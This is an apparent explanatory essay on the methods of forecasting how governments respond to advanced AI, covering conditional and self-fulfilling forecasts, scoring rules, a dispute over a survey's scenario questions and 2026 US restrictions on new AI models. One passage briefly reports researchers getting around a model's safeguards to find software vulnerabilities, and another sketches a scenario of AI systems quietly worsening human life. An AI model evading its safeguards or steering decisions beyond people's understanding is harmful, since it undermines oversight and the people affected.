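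The evidence is thin because it comes from eight people who spent no more than a minute on some of their forecasts. Good questions may also do little to settle disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about extinction from AI and skeptics. The two sides were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to narrow the gap by only about one point.

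The method could work for response forecasts too. An ultimate question might be whether the US and China will jointly ban training superintelligent systems by 2045. Interviewees would name the elections, accidents or court rulings that would most change their answer, and some of those would resolve within a few years.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

The workshop's 30% and 10% don't show that a catastrophe would triple the chance of restrictions. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and a warning event has an 80% chance of happening if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. Suppose also that legislators ignore warning events, and have a 40% chance of passing a law if progress is rapid and a 10% chance if it is slow. The chance of a law would then be 34% if a warning event happens and 16% if it doesn't, even though the event has no effect on legislators,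 because rapid progress makes both the event and the law more likely.

Suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing if progress is rapid and a 10% chance if it is slow. If a warning event occurs, there is an 80% chance that progress is rapid, so the chance of the law is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%. If no event occurs, there is an 80% chance that progress is slow, so the chance of the law is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%. The law is about twice as likely after a warning event, even though the event has no effect on it, because rapid progress makes both more likely.

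*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that conditional probabilities in prediction markets mix an action's effects with what the action reveals. If the US president sent forces to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, people would raise their estimates of the risk of nuclear war, partly because American and Russian forces might clash and partly because the order would suggest that the president was willing to take other risks. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when someone brings B about.

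The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to choose policies, replied that traders will settle on whichever kind of conditional wins them bets, and that decision-makers should use the same kind. But he had warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when a decision reveals something only the decision-makers knew.

The number a reader needs depends on how they will use it. A company needs the ordinary conditional probability to judge whether to expect a law after an accident, but a government that wants to know whether a law would prevent accidents needs an estimate of the law's effect on them.

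A conditional forecast is easily mistaken for an estimate of a policy's effect. Workshop participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents built on language models would learn to improve themselves if the US did not restrict automated access to the models, and a 67% chance if it did. Metaculus concluded that promoting such a restriction could have a large impact. But a US government that restricted access would probably be cautious about AI in other ways, which could account for part of the gap. The participants may have allowed for this, since they discussed how the policies would work, but the question's wording didn't require it.

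In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The institute cautions that such comparisons only "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

Organizers can reduce the problem by holding a suspected common cause fixed. In the example above, they could ask for the chance of a law if progress is rapid, first with a warning event and then without one. Both answers would be 40%, which shows that the event makes no difference. However, each extra factor at least doubles the number of questions.

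### Forecasts that nobody can score

If AI progress isn't rapid, no one will find out whether A's 60% or B's 25% was the better forecast, and only their forecasts for that case can be scored. If no law passes, A's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and B's 5% gets 0.0025. B's score is slightly better, but the scores don't measure which of them understands how governments respond to rapid progress.

This also weakens the incentive to answer carefully. A thinks there is a 90% chance that the 60% will never be scored, so A loses little by guessing, or by picking a number that sends a political message. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes forecasts for conditions that can arise from those for conditions that can't. It cites an earlier proof that, when a decision-maker uses the forecasts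 to choose an action, scoring rules in general can't guarantee a reward for accuracy about the actions not taken.

For superintelligence, the condition might not be met for decades, if ever. Organizers can at least include some questions whose conditions are likely to be met soon, such as a serious AI-related cyberattack within a year, so that each panelist builds up a record on conditional questions.

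### One text, different worlds

Panelists who read the same scenario may picture different things. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the slow-progress scenario in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a world where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on an online forum, describes the same scenario as nearly AGI or AGI outright. Other people in the debate thought that existing AI had already reached or nearly reached that level.

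Such misunderstandings can make panelists appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two panelists agree that a licensing law has a 10% chance of passing if AI stays an assistant and a 50% chance if it can replace most office workers. If one thinks the slow scenario means AI stays an assistant and the other thinks it means AI can replace most office workers, they will answer 10% and 50%, and the organizers will conclude that they disagree about politics. Two panelists who do disagree about politics can also give the same number because they are imagining different worlds.

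A scenario about superintelligence leaves even more details unspecified. In the workshop's "Gatekeeper" scenario, an international organization with shared global governance controls a single system that is arguably superintelligent. Governments would surely treat that system differently from one that belonged to a company, or one that only an intelligence agency knew about. If a scenario doesn't specify who owns the system or whether it is secret, each panelist has to supply those details.

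More detail in the scenario helps, but each added detail also makes the scenario less likely, so the forecast applies to fewer possible futures. Organizers may do better to keep the scenario short and ask panelists to write down their assumptions. The organizers can then see which differences between forecasts come from different assumptions.

### The response begins before superintelligence

Weaker systems will almost certainly have changed laws and public opinion before superintelligence arrives, so a panelist can't assume that it will arrive in today's politics. The US export-control directive of June 2026 was a response to models well short of superintelligence. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The workshop's estimate of an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 also implies that governments would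 probably have dealt with at least one AI emergency before superintelligence arrived.

Earlier responses could make later ones stronger or weaker. A modest licensing law creates an agency with staff and legal powers, which makes stricter rules easier to introduce. But it may also convince legislators that they have already dealt with the problem. If a government responds to a false alarm, voters may take the next warning less seriously.

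A panel can forecast the response in stages. The organizers might first ask how governments will respond to AI that can do most office work, then, for each possible answer, how they will respond to AI that can do most scientific research. The number of paths grows quickly. Two possible responses at each of five stages already make 32 paths, so the organizers have to choose a few. They could choose by value of information, which is how much a forecast for each path would improve decisions.

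The AI may also influence the response. In "Gatekeeper", the superintelligent system helps govern weaker ones and supports an agreement that prevents anyone from building a rival. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", another of the workshop's scenarios, people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems in 2026 and 2027. Life gets markedly worse for humans around 2028, and few if any of them understand what is going wrong.

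Knowledge of how parliaments and voters have behaved would be much less useful if AI systems shaped government decisions. A forecast of the government's response would then depend on what the systems advised and whether officials followed the advice. This in turn depends on whether the systems do what their owners want, which political experts have no special ability to judge. At a minimum, organizers should ask panelists whether they are assuming that humans still make the decisions.

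### Forecasts that change what they predict

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasts don't affect the world. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority, and their reactions would change the outcome. But a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction and publish a number that still comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it for elections the same year.

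*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple argument that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Let p be the probability that a panel publishes, and r(p) the true probability after people have reacted to it. The forecast confirms itself if r(p) = p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, r(p) can't be lower than p when p is 0, or higher than p when p is 1. The curve of r(p) therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where r(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere, and a forecast at that point confirms itself.

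Suppose a panel forecasts whether a licensing law will pass, and AI companies lobby harder against the law when the forecast is higher. Let r(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p be the true probability that the law passes when the published forecast is p. If the forecast is zero, the companies don't lobby and the law has a 70% chance of passing. Each percentage point added to the forecast lowers that chance by half a percentage point.

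A panel that publishes the 70% will be wrong, because the true probability then falls to 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Publishing 35% doesn't work either, because the companies lobby less and the probability rises to 52.5%. A forecast p that stays correct after publication must satisfy p = 0.7 − 0.5p. This gives 1.5p = 0.7, so p is about 47%. If the panel publishes 47%, the companies lobby just enough to bring the probability down to 47%.

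A panel that surveys people repeatedly might happen to find a forecast that stays accurate after it is published. Suppose it publishes 70% in the first wave, then corrects each later forecast for how people reacted to the previous one. The forecasts run 70%, 35%, 52.5%, 43.8%, 48.1%, and approach 47%. They converge only because the reaction is mild, with each extra point in the published forecast lowering the true probability by half a point. If publishing a forecast of p instead made the true probability 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 70% and 30% forever, even though a published forecast of 50% would be accurate.

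#### When the argument fails

The 1954 result requires the response to change continuously with the forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example where the response jumps. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave and a forecast of 50% or less guarantees it, so no published forecast can be right. An AI regulator with a fixed rule, such as halting all training runs when a panel's forecast chance of a disaster goes above 10%, would create the same problem. Jumps are less likely when the outcome depends on thousands of voters, because they won't all change their minds at the same forecast.

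Even when a self-confirming forecast exists, the panel may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters would need to know the whole response function, which is how the outcome depends on the forecast they publish, including how far people will believe them. No one knows this function for a law about superintelligence. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

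There can also be several self-confirming forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and in this example forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. By choosing among them, the forecaster partly decides whether the bank fails. Palacio-Vera calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road that they expect to be busy. Some governments might be trackers and regulate AI only if they expected others to, while others might be hermits and hold back in the hope of attracting companies from stricter countries.

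Forecasts of public opinion may fulfill themselves in a similar way. *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* explains that people sometimes move toward the policy position that polls show is most popular. A widely reported forecast that most voters will demand a ban on superintelligence could make that demand seem normal and increase support for it.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasts can be right on average despite the jumps if forecasters make many of them and choose partly at random. In the Covid example, a forecaster could publish a number just above 50% half the time and just below it the other half. The wave would then come half the time, matching the average forecast. But the forecasts would be useless, because each would be close to 50% when the wave was certain either to come or not to come. Perdomo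 shows more generally that such forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many similar cases, and superintelligence may arrive only once.

Conditional forecasts offer a more practical solution. In the Covid example, a forecaster can publish a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both forecasts remain true whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the variable that the forecaster conditions on.

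A panel forecasting AI disasters could give one forecast that assumes strict regulation and one that doesn't. This is harder when forecasting responses, because regulation is what the panel is trying to predict. The panel would instead have to make separate forecasts under different assumptions about whatever its own forecast might change, such as how much AI companies spend on lobbying, and it could only do this for the effects it had thought of.

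#### Shading an answer

If a published forecast can change policy, a panelist who wants a policy has a reason to shade their answer, meaning to report something other than what they believe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast as one that pulls the true probability toward itself:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability

Here α, from 0 to 1, is how strongly a forecast pulls the law's chance of passing toward the forecast itself. If α = 0.2 and a law has a 40% chance, an honest forecast of 40% leaves that chance unchanged, but a forecast of 90% raises it to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. Exaggerating worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.41, but someone who thinks the law would prevent a catastrophe may gladly accept the worse score.

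Whether to shade a forecast up or down depends on how people will react to it. In the lobbying example, a supporter of the law should report a low number, because a forecast of 20% would keep the companies from lobbying and give the law a 60% chance of passing.

Even panelists with no interest in the policy may misreport their beliefs, because prizes for accuracy no longer reward honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. In the bank example, a forecaster who publishes 10% or 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. One who publishes 100% causes enough panic to make a run 94.6% likely, and is rewarded for it with an expected score of 0.054, the lowest and therefore best available. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common when forecasters aimed for the best score.

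For today's AI panels these effects are probably small, since few voters or legislators follow their results closely. One person can also barely move the median of a panel of several hundred, but can move it much more in a group the size of the workshop's teams. If five people believe 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the one who believes 20% reports 90%, the median rises from 30% to 40%.

Panelists may shade their forecasts toward the outcomes they want. Organizers can look for this by asking panelists separately what they want to happen and comparing the answers with their forecasts. A match doesn't prove shading, because people who expect AI to cause serious harm may both want a law and sincerely believe that the harm will lead to one.

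## How can a forecast be scored when the outcome is distant or hard to define?

Organizers usually reward honest effort by comparing forecasts with what happened and paying the most accurate forecasters. That is difficult for questions about superintelligence. If a panelist forecasts in 2026 whether governments will ban some AI systems by 2050, organizers may have to wait 24 years to score the forecast, and few people will work harder today for a prize that far off. If the question is whether society will have "accepted" AI judges by 2050, people may still disagree then about whether it has.

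Organizers can replace a vague outcome with a specific test. For example, they could count AI judges as accepted if most adults tell a named pollster that they would let one hear their case. But strict criteria can exclude events that many people would count, as with the US order of June 2026. Organizers can also appoint referees. LEAP asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues will count the help as substantial if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. They decided not to score a question about AI's overall impact on society by 2040, because they considered the answer inherently subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

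### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a panelist believes that a law has probability p of passing, but reports y. If the law passes, the Brier score is (1 − y)², and if it fails, the score is y². The panelist's expected score is therefore:

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

The panelist's report doesn't affect the last term, p(1 − p). The term (y − p)² is zero if y = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Misreporting raises the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief, so reporting a 70% belief as 90% adds 0.2², or 0.04.

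Some reasonable-looking scores reward panelists for reporting probabilities they don't believe. If organizers used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, a panelist who believes an event is 70% likely would do best by claiming to be certain, because their expected gap would be 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.42 for reporting 70%.

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the mathematics. There are infinitely many proper scores, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 79% has a better expected Brier score than one of 60%, but the 60% forecast does slightly better under the logarithmic score, a common alternative.

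All of these scores need an outcome. The methods below replace it with either an earlier event or other people's answers. Researchers call the second approach intersubjective resolution.

### Near-term indicators

Organizers can score forecasts on related questions that will be settled sooner. For the question about a ban by 2050, they might ask whether any national legislature will vote on one by 2028. The Brier score gives panelists a reason to report what they believe about the 2028 question, but the prize doesn't depend on their 2050 forecasts. Organizers have to assume that people who forecast the vote well will also forecast the ban well.

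There is little evidence on whether accuracy on short-run questions predicts accuracy on long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, about its tournament on existential risk, treats the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question that forecasts for 2030 should help answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as hard to find.

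An indicator, like an event in a conditional tree, can also help a panelist update a distant forecast. But the size of the update depends on how the panelist thinks the indicator and the distant outcome are linked, and one vote can't show whether the panelist was right about that link.

A whole panel can also score well on indicators because its members share an assumption that later stops being true. For example, panelists who always predict that legislatures will do nothing might have excellent records until the first major AI disaster leads them to act.

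### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for scoring forecasts on questions that may never have a checkable answer. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that work separately. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and their prize shrinks with the square of the gap between their prediction and that median.

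A forecaster who thinks the other group is capable and trying to get the answer right should expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth. Reporting that estimate honestly gives the forecaster the best expected score if they expect the other group to have the same information and no bias in either direction.

Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize, and whose best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others. Suppose a panelist puts the chance of a ban at 20% but expects the other group to say 60%. Their best report would be 40% if they care equally about the truth and the prize, and 60% if they care only about the prize.

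Forecasters might also agree on an answer without researching the question carefully. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will do the serious modeling, and that everyone who does it will reach the same answer, only 500 million is stable. This is one reason to recruit people who care about their reputations.

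Another difficulty is that a forecaster may ignore information that only they have, such as an important article in an uncommon language, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. However, whoever finds it still has to persuade enough of the group to move the median.

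#### Testing the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- One group competed for $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes.
- Another competed for the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.
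- A control group knew that a lottery would choose the winners.

On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group judged on real outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two (p = 0.40), and both did significantly better than the control group. But when the researchers also scored participants' high and low estimates, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the group judged on real outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). Karger and colleagues' summary that the two methods are equally accurate therefore fits their main measure better than their second one.

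The test was also easier than one about superintelligence would be. The outcomes were less than a month away, and the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing to predict those outcomes. On a question whose outcome can't be checked, both groups would only be trying to match each other's answers.

Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions without checkable answers by asking superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. To separate a policy's effect from the circumstances that might lead to it, the forecasters assumed that the government introduced the policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Their answers converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues think holds up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy because the forecasters earned more by agreeing.

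Reciprocal scoring can give a worse score to a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose both groups think a ban has a 60% chance, and one member correctly thinks it has a 20% chance. When scored against the other group's median, that member receives a penalty of (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for reporting 20% and no penalty for reporting 60%. If the forecast were scored against the real outcome, reporting 20% would have the lower expected penalty, 0.16 compared with 0.32. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting forecasters with strong track records, who are less likely to share a bias, but no one has a track record of forecasting how governments respond to superintelligence.

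### Proxy scoring

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy, a substitute probability that is available immediately. A forecaster who reports y when the proxy is q scores (y − q)², where lower is again better.

Forecasters don't know the proxy's value when they answer, so they can expect to score best by reporting the average value they expect it to have. That report is honest if the average equals the probability they believe. Any single proxy value can be far from the truth as long as the errors cancel out on average.

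In practice, the proxy usually comes from the forecasters themselves. Witkowski and colleagues took the group's average and moved it further from 50%, so that an average of 70% became a proxy of 84%. They tested this on 98 questions from a 2013–2014 geopolitical forecasting tournament by trying to identify the better forecaster in pairs who had answered many of the same questions. With 30 questions, they estimated that scores based on real outcomes identified the better forecaster 82% of the time, and proxy scores 73%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores did slightly better, probably because one surprising outcome matters a lot in a short record.

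This suggests organizers could identify good forecasters years before the outcomes are known. But Witkowski and colleagues didn't test forecasters' honesty, leaving that for later research.

A shared error biases the proxy too. If a panel's average is 60% when the true chance is 20%, moving the average away from 50% in the same way gives a proxy of 69%. A member who correctly says 20% then scores even worse than under reciprocal scoring.

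### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec introduced another method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). It is for questions of opinion, such as whether society has accepted AI judges. Each panelist answers yes or no and predicts what share of the others will give each answer.

The prediction scores better the closer it is to the actual shares of yes and no answers. The yes-or-no answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. An answer therefore scores higher the more common it is relative to those predictions.

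Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the panelists who think society has accepted AI judges expect half the panel to say yes, and those who disagree expect only 20% to say yes. If the votes turn out as each side expects, these are the scores for each answer:

| Panelist's real opinion | Score for answering yes | Score for answering no |
|---|---|---|
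| Yes | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | −0.18 | 0.09 |

Both kinds of panelist expect to do better by telling the truth. Prelec's proof assumes that the group is large, that members who hold the same opinion make the same predictions, and that each person expects the others to be honest.

In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey of about 2,000 psychologists. They told some respondents that more truthful answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which the method led people to answer online surveys more honestly. Some of the effect may come from telling people that honesty is rewarded, because few respondents would work out the scoring.

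The method rewards sincere opinions even if they are wrong, so panelists can earn high scores when most of them misjudge what the public thinks. Groups can also settle on dishonest answers that no one gains by abandoning alone, which is also a problem for reciprocal and proxy scoring. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether this happens in practice.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

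One of LEAP's first questions asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match for AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to hold the vote that December. It can then score the forecasts against the result, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true.

In a paper released on November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented the average answers as probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. But in a footnote, they said the question asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

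Within days, a critic on an online forum pointed out that the words "best matching" were missing from the figures, and a co-author agreed to add them. The critic then argued that the answers weren't probabilities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The author initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, and cited the papers on proxy and reciprocal scoring as examples of resolving questions through other people's judgments. But those methods use other people's forecasts to score a probability, not to turn a share of votes into one. A second critic also raised the issue with the institute, which had corrected the wording in both its paper and its online announcement by December 2.

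#### Why a share is not a probability

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 70% of the panel to vote "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 15% to vote "rapid" anyway. The share they should expect is:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 15% = 14% + 12% = 26%

LEAP scores such estimates by their squared error, so this panelist's best answer is 26%, even though they expect the vote to be either 70% or 15%. Someone with the same beliefs could instead answer 15%, by naming the most likely result, or 20%, by misreading the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread the question, and we can't tell from the corrected wording how many others did.

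The share and the probability are equal if the panelist is sure that everyone will vote "rapid" when progress is rapid and no one will when it isn't. They can also be equal by chance. In the example, if 7.5% of the panel would vote "rapid" when progress isn't rapid, the expected share would be 14% + 6% = 20%.

We can't tell whether the original wording made rapid progress sound too likely or not likely enough. If a forecaster expects rapid progress to receive 70% of the votes if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, an answer of 23% implies about a 15% chance of rapid progress. If the expected shares are 60% and 2%, the same answer implies about a 36% chance.

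The researchers told the second critic that they had asked about the vote because they couldn't score a direct question about rapid progress. They also argued that the panel's judgment is more reliable than one member's, because one member might stubbornly call any progress rapid. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the researchers could also have asked for each panelist's own probability, as the critic suggested, since LEAP already included at least one forecast that no one would score.

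They also said that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, which is fair. For example, the median expert's forecast that white-collar jobs would grow by 2% by the end of 2030 also supports the conclusion that experts expect less change than AI company leaders do.

#### How slow was "slow"?

The first critic also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher with occasional human help. At the time, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. Panelists had no option with less progress than the slow scenario.

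The critic worried that calling this scenario "slow" would make panelists expect more progress than they otherwise would. A question's wording can change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 study by the institute, people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

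The author replied that "best matching" lets panelists choose "slow" for futures even slower than that scenario, and that adding more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. LEAP's other questions cover a wider range of possibilities. The author regarded the extinction result as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, but said LEAP was running its own tests of wording effects.

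The software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The author is also right that someone who expected no progress could correctly choose "slow", so a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects household robots or from someone who expects AI to stop improving. Murphy and colleagues' original summary mentioned only the second possibility, describing the 28% as the chance that progress would level off near current capabilities.

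## What have panels forecast about governments, and what has happened since?

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in the release of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its LEAP panel, in the panel's ninth survey, when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

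Panelists apparently didn't think governments would wait for a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Together, these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). Although the comparison is rough, that is only about a third of the chance of a release restriction by 2030.

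In explaining their forecasts, panelists focused on Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Those who expected an early government restriction thought governments would soon follow Anthropic's example, perhaps first through Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Those who expected a late restriction thought companies' restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments would regulate the use of models rather than their release.

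The survey also asked whether large democracies would become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) would join them, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. Panelists who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

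These figures don't show how much rapid progress adds to the risk. Someone whose middle estimate is two authoritarian states could still think there is a sizable chance of four or more. To measure the increase, we would also need the panel's probability of four or more without assuming rapid progress.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, the day before LEAP's survey closed. According to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the company said Fable was similar in capability to the Mythos model it had withheld in April, but with safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, only to a few trusted organizations.

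Amazon researchers then reportedly found a way around the safeguards that let people use Fable to search for software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from citizens, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The order came too late to count toward LEAP's question, though the same order on June 8 would probably have resolved it. Officials had wanted to act sooner. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

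The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on June 26, then lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic had built a system to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases.

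The order is hard to interpret as evidence of how governments respond to dangerous AI, because the US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court over the label. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A panelist could have predicted the order by following that dispute, without knowing much about AI.

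### Did the limits on GPT-5.6 resolve the question?

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest any known event has come to resolving LEAP's question. On June 26 OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch at the US government's request and giving the model to a small group of vetted partners first, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says the request came from two White House offices and every early customer needed government approval. The article calls this the first known case of the US government directly influencing a major commercial model's release schedule before its public launch.

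This was a first public release, and the government was concerned that people would use the model for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the government restricted anything, because OpenAI agreed to a request, while the institute's explanation of its criteria refers to a directive. But the request came two weeks after an order had taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers."

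The Forecasting Research Institute left the matter open in its report on the survey and said it would monitor news about GPT-5.6. The case would probably not count under a strict reading of the criteria, because the government used no legal power. It is still important evidence about whether governments will hold back powerful models.

Later interventions were also informal. In June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. If officials privately ask a company to hold back a model and the company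 agrees, anyone who has to resolve the question may never find out.

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK government's testers until the US had reviewed them (Reuters, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). An unnamed official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The request didn't limit what the public could use, so it doesn't resolve the question either.

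### How the panelists' reasons held up

Even if the question stays open, we can check the panelists' reasons against events. The early forecasters were right that strong hacking abilities would soon lead a government to act. But they expected the EU to act first, under powers that took effect in August. Instead, the US acted first, in June, using export-control law written for other purposes. Chatham House points out that the administration had previously indicated it wouldn't regulate powerful AI in this way. A forecaster who relied on its stated policy would have been surprised.

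The late forecasters were right that companies would keep restraining themselves. In September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer. But this restraint didn't replace state action, since the government intervened even after Anthropic had withheld one model in April and put safeguards on the next. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also urged federal pauses in AI training. A company that puts itself at a disadvantage by holding back has a reason to want rules that bind its competitors too.

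The late group's other argument, that governments regulate products after release, fits the order on Fable 5 but not the request about GPT-5.6.

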